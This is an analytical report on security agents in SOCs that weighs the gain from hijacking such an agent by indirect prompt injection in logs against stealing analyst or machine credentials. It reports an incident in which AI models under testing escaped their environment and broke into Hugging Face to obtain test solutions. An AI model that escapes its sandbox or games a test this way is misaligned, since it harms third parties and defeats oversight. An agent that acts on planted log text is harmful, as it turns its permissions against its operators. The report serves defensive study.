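# What attackers gain from hijacking a security agent compared with stealing an analyst's credentials

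## Security teams, their tools and the agents that now use them

A security operations centre (SOC) watches an organisation's computers and accounts for attacks and responds to them. Some SOCs now hand part of that work to a security agent, a system built on a large language model that investigates alerts by calling software tools. In some deployments, the agent also disconnects machines from the network or disables accounts. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes an industry moving from chatbots that answer analysts' questions towards more autonomous agents. Barnes (2026), in *OpenSec*, cites the research firm Omdia, which counted more than 50 startups in the field in 2025.

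An attacker who can influence a security agent might use its permissions against the organisation that runs it. But attackers can already get those permissions in other ways, such as stealing an analyst's login. How much more they gain by hijacking the agent depends first on what a security team's tools can do.

### One alert, from sign-in to response

Suppose someone signs in to an accountant's account at three in the morning, after several failed attempts, from a country where the company has no staff. The identity platform, which holds the company's accounts and checks their passwords, accepts the sign-in and records it. A copy of the record goes to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that collects and searches logs from across the company. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a SIEM also compares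 incoming logs with rules and a baseline of ordinary activity, and raises an alert when it finds something unusual. This sign-in raises an alert because it matches a rule about unexpected locations.

The alert becomes a ticket in the ticketing system, which tracks who is handling what. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, suggests creating and assigning tickets automatically for certain types of alert. An analyst can add findings to the ticket, pass it to a more senior colleague or close it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues report in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) that analysts in large operations process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and only a negligible fraction turn out to be confirmed break-ins. An alert closed at this first stage, called tier-1 triage, may never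 get a second look.

Triage mostly happens in the SIEM. The analyst searches for other sign-ins from the same address and for whatever the account did next, and finds that the account opened a session on a file server. The analyst handles the server itself through EDR (endpoint detection and response), which is software on each machine that detects attacks and receives commands from a central console. According to Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device*, an analyst using the company's EDR console can scan the machine, collect a package of evidence, restrict which programs may run, open a remote shell, or isolate the machine. Isolation cuts every network connection except the one to the EDR service, so the analyst can keep working while the intruder is shut out. The remote shell can run scripts, so anyone allowed to use it has something close to control of every machine their role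 covers.

The intruder can still use the accountant's account. In the identity platform, the analyst can disable the account, end its active sessions or force a password change. Microsoft's platform checks that the analyst's role permits the action before carrying it out, then records it in an audit log.

Changes like these, made to stop an attack, are called response actions, and each does damage when used on the wrong target. Disabling an account locks out its rightful owner. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V software cuts off every virtual machine on it.

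Automated response is older than language models. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform carries out playbooks, which are lists of steps written in advance for a given type of event, such as quarantining a machine, blocking traffic or revoking a credential. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform can mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and disrupt services by isolating the wrong thing. An outsider could exploit that to a degree by producing the events that trigger a playbook, but the steps in the playbook would stay the same. An agent has no fixed list of steps and chooses each one based on what it has just read.

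### How a security agent works

The cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe the parts of an agent in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). An agent has a trigger that starts it, a goal, a model that selects the next step, tools it can call, and permissions that determine what those tools may access. For a security agent, the trigger is typically an alert.

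In the example of the accountant's sign-in, software around the model assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the alert. The model generates text that includes a request to a tool, such as a SIEM search for everything the account did in the past day. The software runs the search with the agent's permissions and adds the results to the prompt. The model then generates text from the updated prompt, either requesting another search or finishing with a report that gives a verdict and reasons. In some systems, the agent also takes a response action.

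Tsegai and colleagues tested agents on this job by replaying four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and drawing a sample of 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks. An agent received one alert at a time, could run four kinds of search and look up which machine was which, and had to escalate the alert to a person or dismiss it. Five common agent designs, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model from April 2025, dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. When none of an agent's searches returned a record, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts, as though the lack of results were evidence that there had been no attack. A sixth design on the same model, in which separate agents challenge and then judge the proposed verdict, dismissed only 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts.

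Nearly all of the attack alerts came from website scanning, so these rates may not carry over to quieter intrusions. They still provide a baseline, because they show that a poorly designed agent closes many real alerts without being manipulated. An attacker who manipulates such an agent into closing one more may have gained only what could have happened by chance.

### Agents that read, propose or act

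Security agents differ most in what they are allowed to do after reaching a verdict. The most cautious designs only let the agent read data. The agents in the experiment just described could only search the SIEM, and a triage prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) runs inside a software layer that enforces read-only actions and logs every decision. These agents cannot isolate a machine or disable an account, but their verdicts can still determine whether a person ever sees an alert.

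Other agents propose response actions and wait for approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) recommends this arrangement for any action that is high-impact or changes the state of a system, and suggests that AI draft containment steps for uncertain cases so that human responders can review them. The protection depends on how carefully responders review the proposals. A responder who approves an isolation after reading only the agent's own summary has not checked the evidence.

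Finally, some agents act alone. Barnes built a simulator for agents of this type, with tools to query logs, fetch emails and alerts, isolate a machine, block an internet domain, reset a user's account and submit a report. The agent has 15 steps, during which a simulated attacker moves from a phishing email towards stealing data. Barnes ran four leading models of the time through 40 episodes each. All of them identified the real threat when they acted, but depending on the model, 45% to 82.5% of episodes also included at least one containment action against the wrong target. Barnes interprets this as a lack of restraint. Every scenario also contained text planted to mislead the agent, so these figures don't cleanly measure how often an agent overreacts when nobody is trying to fool it.

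Official advice is to let agents act on their own only sparingly. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends limiting autonomous actions to ones that are narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible. In a July 2026 notice, it told organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and extend an agent's autonomy only as they gain confidence in it. One deployment can mix all three arrangements, for example by blocking addresses without asking but waiting for a person's approval before disabling an account. Products differ in which actions they let an agent take on its own.

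### Text that attackers write

The record of a failed sign-in contains the username that was tried, which can be any text the sender chooses. Outsiders can also control much of the other data a SIEM stores. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, the contents of web requests, domain-name lookups and browser identifiers (short descriptions that browsers send to websites, which the sender can set at will). All of these reach the logs of any service open to the internet, and the paper assumes an attacker with no credentials and no access to the internal network. One request can carry both an attack and a message to any model that later reads the log.

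Attackers who are already inside write other parts of the evidence. The package that Microsoft's EDR product collects from a Windows machine lists the files in temporary folders because attackers leave files there, and the attackers choose those files' names. *LogJack* (2026) points out that error messages typically repeat the input that caused the error, so any ordinary user of an application can also put words into its logs by making it fail.

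Log fields often hold more text than the documentation suggests. In *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant at the security company LevelBlue found that Windows recorded attempted account names several times longer than the documented 20-character limit. But logging systems also truncate and reformat what they store, and Pandey and Bhujang, who worked with synthetic logs, caution that this may help or hinder an attacker in practice.

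Defenders cannot discard such text, because an analyst who never looks at phishing emails or an intruder's requests has little left to investigate. Barnes makes the same point about agents, that their job exposes them to hostile content. So a server logs the attempted username as usual, the SIEM stores the log, the agent's search retrieves it, and the surrounding software pastes the result into the prompt, in the same stretch of text as the operators' instructions. Developers can label the result as untrusted data, but a language model processes the label and the data in the same way, as text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the model will treat the planted words only as evidence.

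In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in data that a model will read, written so that the model treats it as an instruction or is misled by it. The attack is indirect because the attacker leaves the text where it will end up in a prompt, rather than addressing the model. The text can mislead the model without containing a command. For example, a false note that the activity behind an alert was an authorised test could lead the model to close the alert, just as an order to close it could.

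A hijack occurs when an injection succeeds and a security agent acts for the attacker using its own legitimate permissions. The term covers both a read-only agent that dismisses a real attack and an autonomous agent that isolates the wrong server. Some planted messages don't count as hijacks, most obviously those the model ignores.

### Four kinds of access

Attackers can start with different kinds of access. One is a foothold, which is control of at least one machine or ordinary account inside the target organisation. With a foothold on an accountant's laptop, for instance, the intruder can run programs and use whatever the accountant is allowed to use. A foothold gives no rights in the security tools, and the EDR software on the laptop may be reporting the intruder's activity to the SOC.

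An analyst account is a security team member's login, with that person's roles in the SIEM, the EDR console, the identity platform and the ticketing system. Its value to a thief depends on those roles. A junior analyst may be able to search logs and close tickets, while a senior one may be able to open a remote shell on thousands of machines.

Software, including agents, logs in with machine credentials such as API keys, tokens or service accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal agents' credentials when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them badly. Stealing an agent's token differs from hijacking the agent because the thief can call the tools directly, bypassing any restraint that the model or its instructions would have imposed.

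An attacker can hijack an agent without logging in, by supplying text that leads the agent to make a call under its own identity. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The attacker can reach only the tools that the agent has, and only if the agent reads the text and the model follows it. An attacker who plants the text in a log as a username may also get no reply and have to guess whether it worked, whereas someone logged in to an EDR console sees the result of a command at once.

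An attacker's existing access can overlap with a security agent's, so the harm a hijacked agent could do is a poor measure of what the attacker gains. If the agent can isolate machines, an outsider with no access could hijack it by planting text in a failed login and gain an entirely new power to take a company's server off the network. An intruder who has stolen the account of an analyst with isolation rights could already do this, so the hijack would add nothing unless the agent had broader permissions than the analyst or its actions attracted less suspicion. The intruder on the accountant's laptop falls between the two, with no rights in the security tools but many more places to plant text than the outsider has. The marginal gain from a hijack is what it lets an attacker do beyond what their existing access allows. How large is that gain for an attacker who holds a compromised machine,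 an analyst account or a machine credential, or none of these?

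## What intruders do with stolen security accounts: incident reports

Criminals were logging in as security staff well before SOCs deployed agents, and companies that investigate break-ins have described what the criminals did with that access. Their reports provide a baseline for judging how much more an attacker gains by hijacking an agent. The fullest accounts are of a group of English-speaking criminals that Microsoft calls Octo Tempest. Other companies track overlapping activity as Scattered Spider, 0ktapus or UNC3944.

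### Octo Tempest and the security team's own tools

The group started in 2022 with SIM swaps, in which a criminal moves someone's phone number to another phone to receive that person's calls and login codes. By mid-2023, according to Microsoft, it had become an affiliate of ALPHV, which supplies ransomware to other criminals. To get into a company, its members often research an employee, call the help desk pretending to be that person, imitating the way they speak, and ask for a new password and a new way to receive login codes.

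Once inside, the intruders look for documents about the network's design, the password rules and the places where the company stores credentials. They also take over the accounts of security staff, and Microsoft found that they used these accounts to turn off security products and features. They used EDR and device-management tools (software that IT departments use to configure or erase employees' machines remotely) to allow malicious tools to run, install remote-access programs, copy files containing credentials or private messages, and deliver malicious payloads.

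They could do this using the security tools' normal features. Administrators sometimes have to exempt a harmless program that the EDR software keeps blocking, and an intruder with the same login can exempt a hacking tool. This helps the intruder more than getting an agent to dismiss the tool's alert, because an exempted tool may not trigger an alert. The read-only triage agents described earlier couldn't create such an exemption even if an attacker controlled all their output.

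Security vendors often email their customers when someone changes an important setting. Octo Tempest added rules to security staff's mailboxes that automatically deleted these vendors' emails. CrowdStrike Services Observes SCATTERED SPIDER Escalate Attacks Across Industries describes intruders who set up a mail rule that redirected a compromised user's email to an address they probably controlled. A hijacked agent could add such rules only if its operators had given it permission to change mail settings, which it would not normally need to investigate an alert.

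The intruders also watched the defenders at work. Microsoft saw them join, record and transcribe calls, where they could learn how the victim planned to respond. Microsoft also saw them send taunts and threats over the victim's own chat systems.

Microsoft's description draws on many intrusions and shows that the group did these things more than once. Microsoft doesn't report how many of the intrusions reached a security account, or how long the group kept one. In a July 2025 update, Microsoft still listed the use of EDR and management tools among the group's recent techniques, and reported that the group had moved on to airlines after attacking retailers, food services, hospitality companies and insurers.

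### From one login to every machine

Large companies usually let staff reach many applications through one login, called single sign-on, so a thief who steals that login can reach them too. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found Scattered Spider inside a range of applications, including the console of the EDR vendor CrowdStrike, according to a 2024 report quoted in Dark Reading's *Scattered Spider Pivots to SaaS Application Attacks*. In many of these attacks, the intruders had used stolen credentials to get through single sign-on.

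A compromised account doesn't need to start with access to the EDR console. Anvilogic's *UNC3944 Expands Cyber Operations to SaaS Platforms for Data Theft* (2024) quotes Mandiant's finding that the intruders assigned a compromised account to every application in a victim's installation of Okta, a widely used identity platform. This required an account with administrative rights in Okta, which most employees don't have. With one, the intruders could move between tools without an agent that connects them.

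According to The Cyber Express, Mandiant also found that the group had created API keys in CrowdStrike's console and used them to run commands and test its access further. If the defenders reset the analyst's password but overlook such a key, the intruder may still be able to send commands to the company's machines.

Device-management tools offer similar reach. Mandiant's *Why Are You Texting Me?* (2023) describes how the group used Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, to run scripts on a victim's machines. The scripts weakened the firewall and several protections in Microsoft's Defender security software, then downloaded and ran ALPHV ransomware. The intruders had stored their tools in the victim's own cloud storage, and the machines downloaded them from there.

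In March 2026, attackers used this kind of access to destroy data on a much larger scale at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. An unnamed source told the news site BleepingComputer, in a story republished by Fixed Intel, that the attackers had compromised an administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a company's Microsoft environment. They then sent Intune's wipe command to nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 UTC. Some employees lost personal data because they had enrolled their own phones or computers. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reported disruption to orders, manufacturing and shipping, and hospitals had to reschedule some operations that required implants made for individual patients.

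The device count and the new administrator account come from that one source alone. TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack* reports that Cisco's threat researchers said only that the attackers had probably reached the Intune console, and that the security company Check Point attributed the attack to Handala, a hacking group linked to Iran. Because a Global Administrator can do far more than most analysts, the case is closer to an upper limit on what one stolen login can do than to a typical result of stealing an analyst's account.

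A week after the attack, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) urged organisations to require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends similar approval for an agent's high-impact actions. If a company requires approval for its administrators' actions but not its agent's, the agent could be more useful to an attacker than a single administrator's account. Stealing an account remains the easier way to cause the same damage if only the agent needs approval.

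### A market in console access

*Top Tier Target*, published in 2025 by the EDR vendor SentinelOne, describes criminals buying, selling and renting access to enterprise security tools, including SentinelOne's own console. Sellers advertise on long-established crime forums and increasingly on messaging apps, where Telegram bots handle some of the trade. According to SentinelOne, attackers want console access so they can disable protections, change configurations and suppress detections.

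Many of the logins come from infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords and other login data from infected computers. Criminals trade the stolen data in bulk, and someone searching through it may find a login for a security console. SentinelOne calls this a common and cheap way to get privileged access, and adds that customers who reuse passwords can expose their security tools too. In more targeted attacks, criminals have offered employees $20,000 or more for inside help.

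Those offers indicate what some groups will pay, but they don't set a price for an analyst account, because an employee can help in many ways and SentinelOne doesn't report how many people accepted. Someone advertising on a crime forum may also have nothing to sell. Still, SentinelOne is a better source than someone who only reads the forums, because it can see attempts to misuse its own platform.

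Part of this trade helps attackers evade a victim's defences rather than control them. Some sellers offer to test malware privately against several EDR products, so that the buyer can adjust it before an attack. A ransomware group called Nitrogen poses as a real company to buy genuine EDR licences from small resellers that don't check their customers carefully. A licence lets the group study the product and practise evading it, but doesn't give it access to the consoles of the companies it plans to attack.

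Stolen logins are common well beyond security tools. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) found that 83% of the compromises it examined from the second half of 2025 depended on a compromised identity, whether a person's or a program's. The figure covers every kind of account, so it doesn't measure how often attackers take one from a security team. Still, an attacker who wants an analyst's login can use methods that already work on other people.

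### What a stolen login has to get past

A password alone often isn't enough to log in, because many companies use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code or a tap on a phone. SIM swaps defeat codes sent by text message, and a persuasive phone call can defeat several other methods. In one intrusion that Mandiant investigated, an infostealer had infected an IT contractor's laptop a few weeks earlier. The intruders persuaded the help desk to reset the second factor on an account whose credentials the infection may have exposed.

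Companies can make such calls harder. Google Cloud advises help desks not to verify callers by their date of birth or the last digits of their Social Security number, because the group often has both, and suggests calling back on a registered number before making a high-risk change. Each call also puts the attacker in contact with someone who might become suspicious, whereas planting text in a log doesn't require talking to anyone.

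An attacker can also steal a session that has already passed the checks. After someone logs in, the service gives their browser a session token, which the browser sends with each later request in place of the password. Anyone who copies the token can often continue the session from another computer. CrowdStrike's *Defending Against CORDIAL SPIDER and SNARKY SPIDER with Falcon Shield* describes two groups that phone employees, pretend to be IT support and send them to a fake login page that captures their credentials and session token. Octo Tempest has also bought tokens from other criminals and reused tokens in which the second factor was already marked as complete.

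Some forms of multifactor authentication resist fake pages. A FIDO2 security key, for instance, responds only to the genuine website, so the fake page has nothing useful to pass on. According to Microsoft, Octo Tempest has responded by phoning employees and persuading them to remove the key from their accounts. So even a strong second factor depends on who is allowed to replace it and how carefully they check.

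Having got in, the thief may still have triggered an alert. Microsoft lists three that commonly appear in Octo Tempest intrusions:

- Impossible travel, when one account signs in from two places too far apart for a person to have travelled between them in the time.
- Unfamiliar sign-in properties, when details such as the location or device don't match the account's history.
- Anomalous token, when a session token has unusual characteristics or turns up somewhere unexpected.

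These alerts may not fire, and the group has worked around at least the first. Mandiant found the group routing connections through residential proxies, which are rented home internet connections, so that its sign-ins appeared to come from near the victim. Microsoft also saw the group add trusted locations to the rules that decide which sign-ins need extra checks. Any alert that does fire goes to the SOC, where an intruder using an analyst's account may be able to close it.

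Some defences act without an analyst. Microsoft's July 2025 update describes an automatic response that disables an account it links to Octo Tempest and ends all of the account's sessions. SentinelOne monitors its console for unusual use and revokes access that it finds being misused. A stolen account may therefore last only hours, but that can be enough. The reported wiping of Stryker's devices took three hours, and Mandiant describes UNC3944 reaching critical systems and removing large amounts of data within a few days, fast enough to overwhelm some response teams.

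The thief also leaves traces after signing in. Microsoft advises investigators to look for new exclusions in the EDR settings, newly deployed software and recent changes to administrators' roles. Investigators can usually trace these changes to the account that made them, and the analyst who owns it can say they weren't working at the time. An agent's owners have a harder time telling whether an attacker made the changes, because the agent was supposed to be working, though how much they can learn from its logs depends on the product.

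### Control of one machine

An intruder with a foothold but no security account can do much less. With administrator rights on a machine, they can try to stop its protective software or weaken its settings, but usually only on that machine, and the attempt may raise an alert. Microsoft's tamper protection feature is meant to prevent attackers from stopping security services, and one of the alerts Microsoft associates with Octo Tempest is for tampering of the kind seen in ransomware attacks.

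In several intrusions, UNC3944 created new virtual machines in the victim's cloud environment without the security and logging software that the company required. According to Dark Reading, the group also removed the default Defender protections from machines it had created. This gave it an unmonitored computer on a trusted network. But creating such a machine takes administrative rights in the cloud environment, which an attacker who has only taken over an accountant's laptop doesn't have.

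Disabling the software on one laptop also doesn't stop the SIEM from receiving records of the accountant's sign-ins and of what the account opens on the file server. An intruder can't delete those records from the laptop, so they could still want to hijack a triage agent and make it dismiss alerts from sources other than the laptop.

Who uses a compromised computer can matter more than the rights the intruder has on it. An intruder who takes over an analyst's computer while the analyst is logged in to the EDR console may gain a live console session, and scripts or configuration files on the computer may contain API keys. Either would give the intruder one of the stronger kinds of access, so hijacking a security agent would add less.

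### Machine credentials

Stealing a machine credential is the closest alternative to hijacking an agent. Thinkst's *Introducing the Crowdstrike API Key Canarytoken* (2026) explains why attackers want API keys for EDR consoles. With the right permissions, a key for CrowdStrike's console gives its holder a remote shell on every machine that runs the company's software. A program can't tap a phone to confirm a login, so a machine credential often works without a second factor. The program's owner also expects it to send requests quickly and at any hour, so fast requests at odd hours are less likely to expose an intruder than they would be from an analyst's account.

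Thinkst announced a decoy that exploits intruders' interest in security accounts. A company leaves a valid key where intruders are likely to look, such as on an analyst's computer, but the key belongs to a separate CrowdStrike account that Thinkst runs. When someone tries the key, Thinkst sees the login and alerts the company. Intruders can't tell by looking at a key whether it is a decoy, so testing one risks alerting the company. Thinkst hasn't published figures for how often the decoys catch anyone.

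Stolen machine credentials can also let attackers move from one organisation to another. Help Net Security's *China-linked Murky Panda targets and moves laterally through cloud services* reports that, in at least two cases CrowdStrike analysed, the hacking group Murky Panda broke into providers of online software and used that access to reach their customers. *CrowdStrike Details Surge in China-Linked ‘Murky Panda’ Cloud Intrusions Targeting North America*, Particle.news' summary of CrowdStrike's findings, adds that the attackers obtained application secrets (in effect, passwords for programs), signed in as the providers' software and read customers' mailboxes. A company that runs security agents for many customers could give attackers the same opportunity if it kept their credentials together.

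Defenders have been paying more attention to these credentials. *Cybercrime Observations from the Frontlines* (ElAhdan, McWhirt and colleagues, 2025) first appeared in September 2025 with Mandiant's advice on protecting online business software. By late November, Mandiant had added recommendations for API keys, access tokens and service accounts, after Salesforce warned about applications that connect to its platform.

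The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, shows how far an attacker can get with such credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing system and ran code on one of its machines. The attacker then gained control of the underlying server, collected credentials for cloud services and clusters (groups of servers managed together), and used them to move into several other internal clusters.

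Hugging Face could tell that an AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit software flaws and had deliberately reduced their usual refusals. The models broke out of the test environment and tried to get the test's solutions, which were in Hugging Face's production database. No person directed the attack, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026).

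SANS Internet Storm Center concluded that exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once the models could run code. The models didn't need to phone a help desk or trick an employee into approving a login. Hugging Face still discovered the intrusion when its own language-model system for sorting security data connected several separate signals. The company then revoked the affected credentials, which it could do without knowing who was using them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its models were responsible when it asked for its credentials to be revoked and found that they already had been.

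The investigation also exposed a weakness in using AI for defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with commercial models, through their providers' online services. The providers' safety systems blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own servers, and finished in hours what it said would normally take days. Nobody has suggested that the attacker planned this, but the commands in the log were enough to block some AI analysis without manipulating the models.

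The stolen credentials were for cloud systems and clusters, and Hugging Face doesn't report that any of them controlled its security tools. The case therefore supports the general claim that machine credentials let an attacker move quickly between systems without a human login, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with a security agent's token. SANS Internet Storm Center recommends giving machine credentials few permissions and short lifetimes, which would also make a stolen agent token less useful. Only the limited permissions would help against a hijack, because the agent itself holds a valid token.

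### The intrusions that go unreported

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that respond to break-ins or sell security products. They see the intrusions that somebody noticed, mostly at organisations that use their products or hired them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the median time before discovery at 14 days, up from 11, and attributes most of the increase to long-running espionage and to North Korean workers hired under false identities. That median excludes intrusions that were never discovered.

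Published cases probably overrepresent destructive uses of security accounts, especially stolen analyst accounts. Victims notice ransomware and mass wiping, and investigators who trace these attacks back may find the login that made them possible. A spy could use the same login only to read alerts, learn which activity the SOC had noticed and adjust accordingly. This would change nothing and might never appear in a report.

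Early reports can also be wrong about how an attack worked. Stryker said on 12 March and again on 15 March that it had found no malware, but on 23 March it disclosed that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. Accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion were also revised. Breached.company (2026) counts four accounts published by late August, including one by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that investigated on site without payment. Together, the four accounts overturned the early story, which Breached.company had itself published, that a single agent had worked for one weekend.

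Such reports would be even less likely to cover a hijacked triage agent. If an agent wrongly dismisses the only alert about an intrusion, the SOC may have no reason to investigate. If investigators find the dismissed alert months later, they still have to work out whether planted text caused the mistake. The dismissal alone would not show that it did, because Tsegai and colleagues' agents dismissed many real attacks without any such text.

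## Authority without a login: the theoretical argument

Incident reports contain little information about hijacked security agents, but theory can at least bound what an attacker could gain from hijacking one. The theory goes back to the late 1970s, when someone overwrote a company's billing records through a program that was authorized to change them.

### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its users could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for the compiler to write debugging information to. The compiler also kept a file in a system directory with statistics on which language features people used, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory.

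The company kept its billing records in the same place. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging information. When the compiler asked the operating system to open the file, the operating system found the compiler's licence valid and allowed the request. The compiler then overwrote the billing records.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which one a request relied on. The code that wrote the debugging information was correct when written, but became dangerous when the compiler received the licence for an unrelated purpose.

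Each part of the story has a counterpart in a security agent:

| Tymshare | Security agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The agent |
| The user who runs the compiler | Whoever wrote the text in the log |
| The file name that the user supplies | A planted username or error message |
| The licence to write in the system directory | The agent's permission to isolate machines or close alerts |
| The operating system | The EDR console or ticketing system |
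| The billing file | A server the company needs, or an alert about a real attack |

The agent is more exposed than the compiler was. Tymshare's user needed an account and had to run the compiler, while someone who plants a username needs no account and no way to start the agent, because the alert starts it. The compiler also treated the user's input only as a file name, whereas planted text can influence which tool an agent calls and what it calls the tool on.

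Hardy considered making the compiler reject certain file names, but users had good reasons to write to other directories, and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. Tymshare instead added a way for the compiler to choose between its two authorities, and soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give the compiler.

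That solution is awkward for a security agent, which has to pick its targets from evidence that attackers can influence. The agent must be able to isolate a machine that an intruder controls, even though the intruder won't grant permission.

### Why checking the caller doesn't help

When an agent asks the EDR console to isolate a server, the console can check that the agent's token is genuine and that its role permits isolation. Both checks still pass during a hijack. The agent did send the request, and a stronger login would only confirm that more reliably. The console would also need to check whether sound evidence or a stranger's failed login prompted the request, but an ordinary request doesn't include that information.

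*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends checking two kinds of record whenever an agent calls a tool, one showing who gave the agent its authority and for what, and the other showing where the content that prompted the call came from.

Systems without language models can have the same difficulty. *ACLs Don't* (2009), from HP Laboratories, argues that access control lists, which record who may use what, can't produce correct decisions when more than two parties are involved, because information needed for the decision is lost between messages. It traces two common attacks on websites to this flaw. In both, the victim's browser uses the victim's genuine login to send a request the victim never intended. A hijack also involves at least three parties: the attacker, the agent and the console.

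*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is the right to use something directly, while authority includes any effect a person can cause through others. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read it without having permission. Likewise, an outsider has no permission in the EDR console, but has some authority over it if text they plant can get the agent to isolate a machine. A list of accounts and roles wouldn't show that authority, because it depends on how the agent behaves.

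*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection by two conditions: the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. An agent that emails customer data to a stranger while summarising messages clearly meets both. The second condition is harder to judge for a security agent, because isolating machines and closing alerts are normal parts of its job. A system that checks each action against the task could tell that the agent had isolated the wrong machine only by working out which one the intruder controlled, which is what the agent was supposed to do.

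### Log injection before language models

Attackers could turn text in logs into defensive actions almost two decades before security agents existed. DenyHosts watches a server's logs for repeated failed logins and blocks the addresses they come from. In 2006, Tavis Ormandy of the Gentoo Linux security team found that it could pick out the wrong address. According to *CVE-2006-6301* (2006), an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws, a remote attacker could make DenyHosts 2.5 block any address by putting it in a specially written login name. *CVE-2006-6302* (2006) records the same flaw in Fail2ban, a similar tool. The attacker didn't need an account. Gentoo's *GLSA 200701-01* (2007) warned that an attacker could use the DenyHosts flaw to lock out legitimate users.

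Both tools were confused deputies. They had permission to change the block list, and someone without that permission chose the address.

The developers fixed how the tools handled login names, but other parts of the log had the same weakness. In *Log injection* (2007), Daniel Cid, who wrote the log-analysis tool OSSEC, showed that the then-latest versions of DenyHosts and Fail2ban still accepted false addresses through a different log message. Debian's *CVE-2007-4321* confirms this for Fail2ban 0.8 and earlier, where an attacker could put the address in the text a program sends to identify its version of the login protocol. Cid also found that an attacker could make DenyHosts block every address by supplying a wildcard.

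The developers of Fail2ban and BlockHosts, another affected tool, released patches. DenyHosts had no official patch when Cid wrote, but adding one character to a search pattern fixed the flaw. In a reply to Cid on a security mailing list, Ormandy (2007) still called such software "simply fundamentally flawed" because it acted on text from untrusted sources, and recommended preventing weak passwords instead.

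The harm was limited because these tools could do little except block addresses. An attacker could shut people out of a server but couldn't use the flaw to search its files or close an alert. With a security agent, an attacker who writes a log entry can have many more actions to choose from.

### The "inherently confusable deputy"

A stricter search pattern could fix DenyHosts because its log lines followed a predictable format. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection in language models will ever have an equally dependable fix. David C, its technical director for platforms research, makes the agency's case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's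 data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models don't separate instructions from data in this way.

David C therefore proposes treating a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make misuse less likely and less harmful. David C says that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not be suitable for a model.

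According to David C, an attacker who hijacks a system that calls tools can, in the worst case, do anything they could do with direct access to those tools. Miller and Shapiro's analysis leads to the same limit. Someone's authority has a tighter limit if the programs between them and the tools can be shown to refuse certain requests, but a model's refusals aren't reliable enough for that.

David C also endorses the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Applied strictly, this would leave a security agent almost powerless, because reading a stranger's failed login would reduce it to the stranger's privileges. The agent could still describe what it found to a person or a separate program that decides whether to act. But an agent designed to read attackers' text and isolate machines on its own breaks the rule.

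### What a hijack adds for each attacker

The worst case is an upper limit on harm, and the marginal gain can be much smaller. Besides the attacker's existing access, it depends on how often the hijack works, what it costs and how likely defenders are to notice. For a single action, such as isolating a server, this can be written as:

Marginal gain = (p × V − C − q × L) − D

Here V is the value of the action to the attacker, p is the control rate, C is the cost of writing and planting the text, q is the chance that defenders notice, and L is what the attacker loses if they do. D is the net value of the best way to take the same action with the attacker's existing access, or zero if there isn't one. A negative result means the attacker is better off without the agent.

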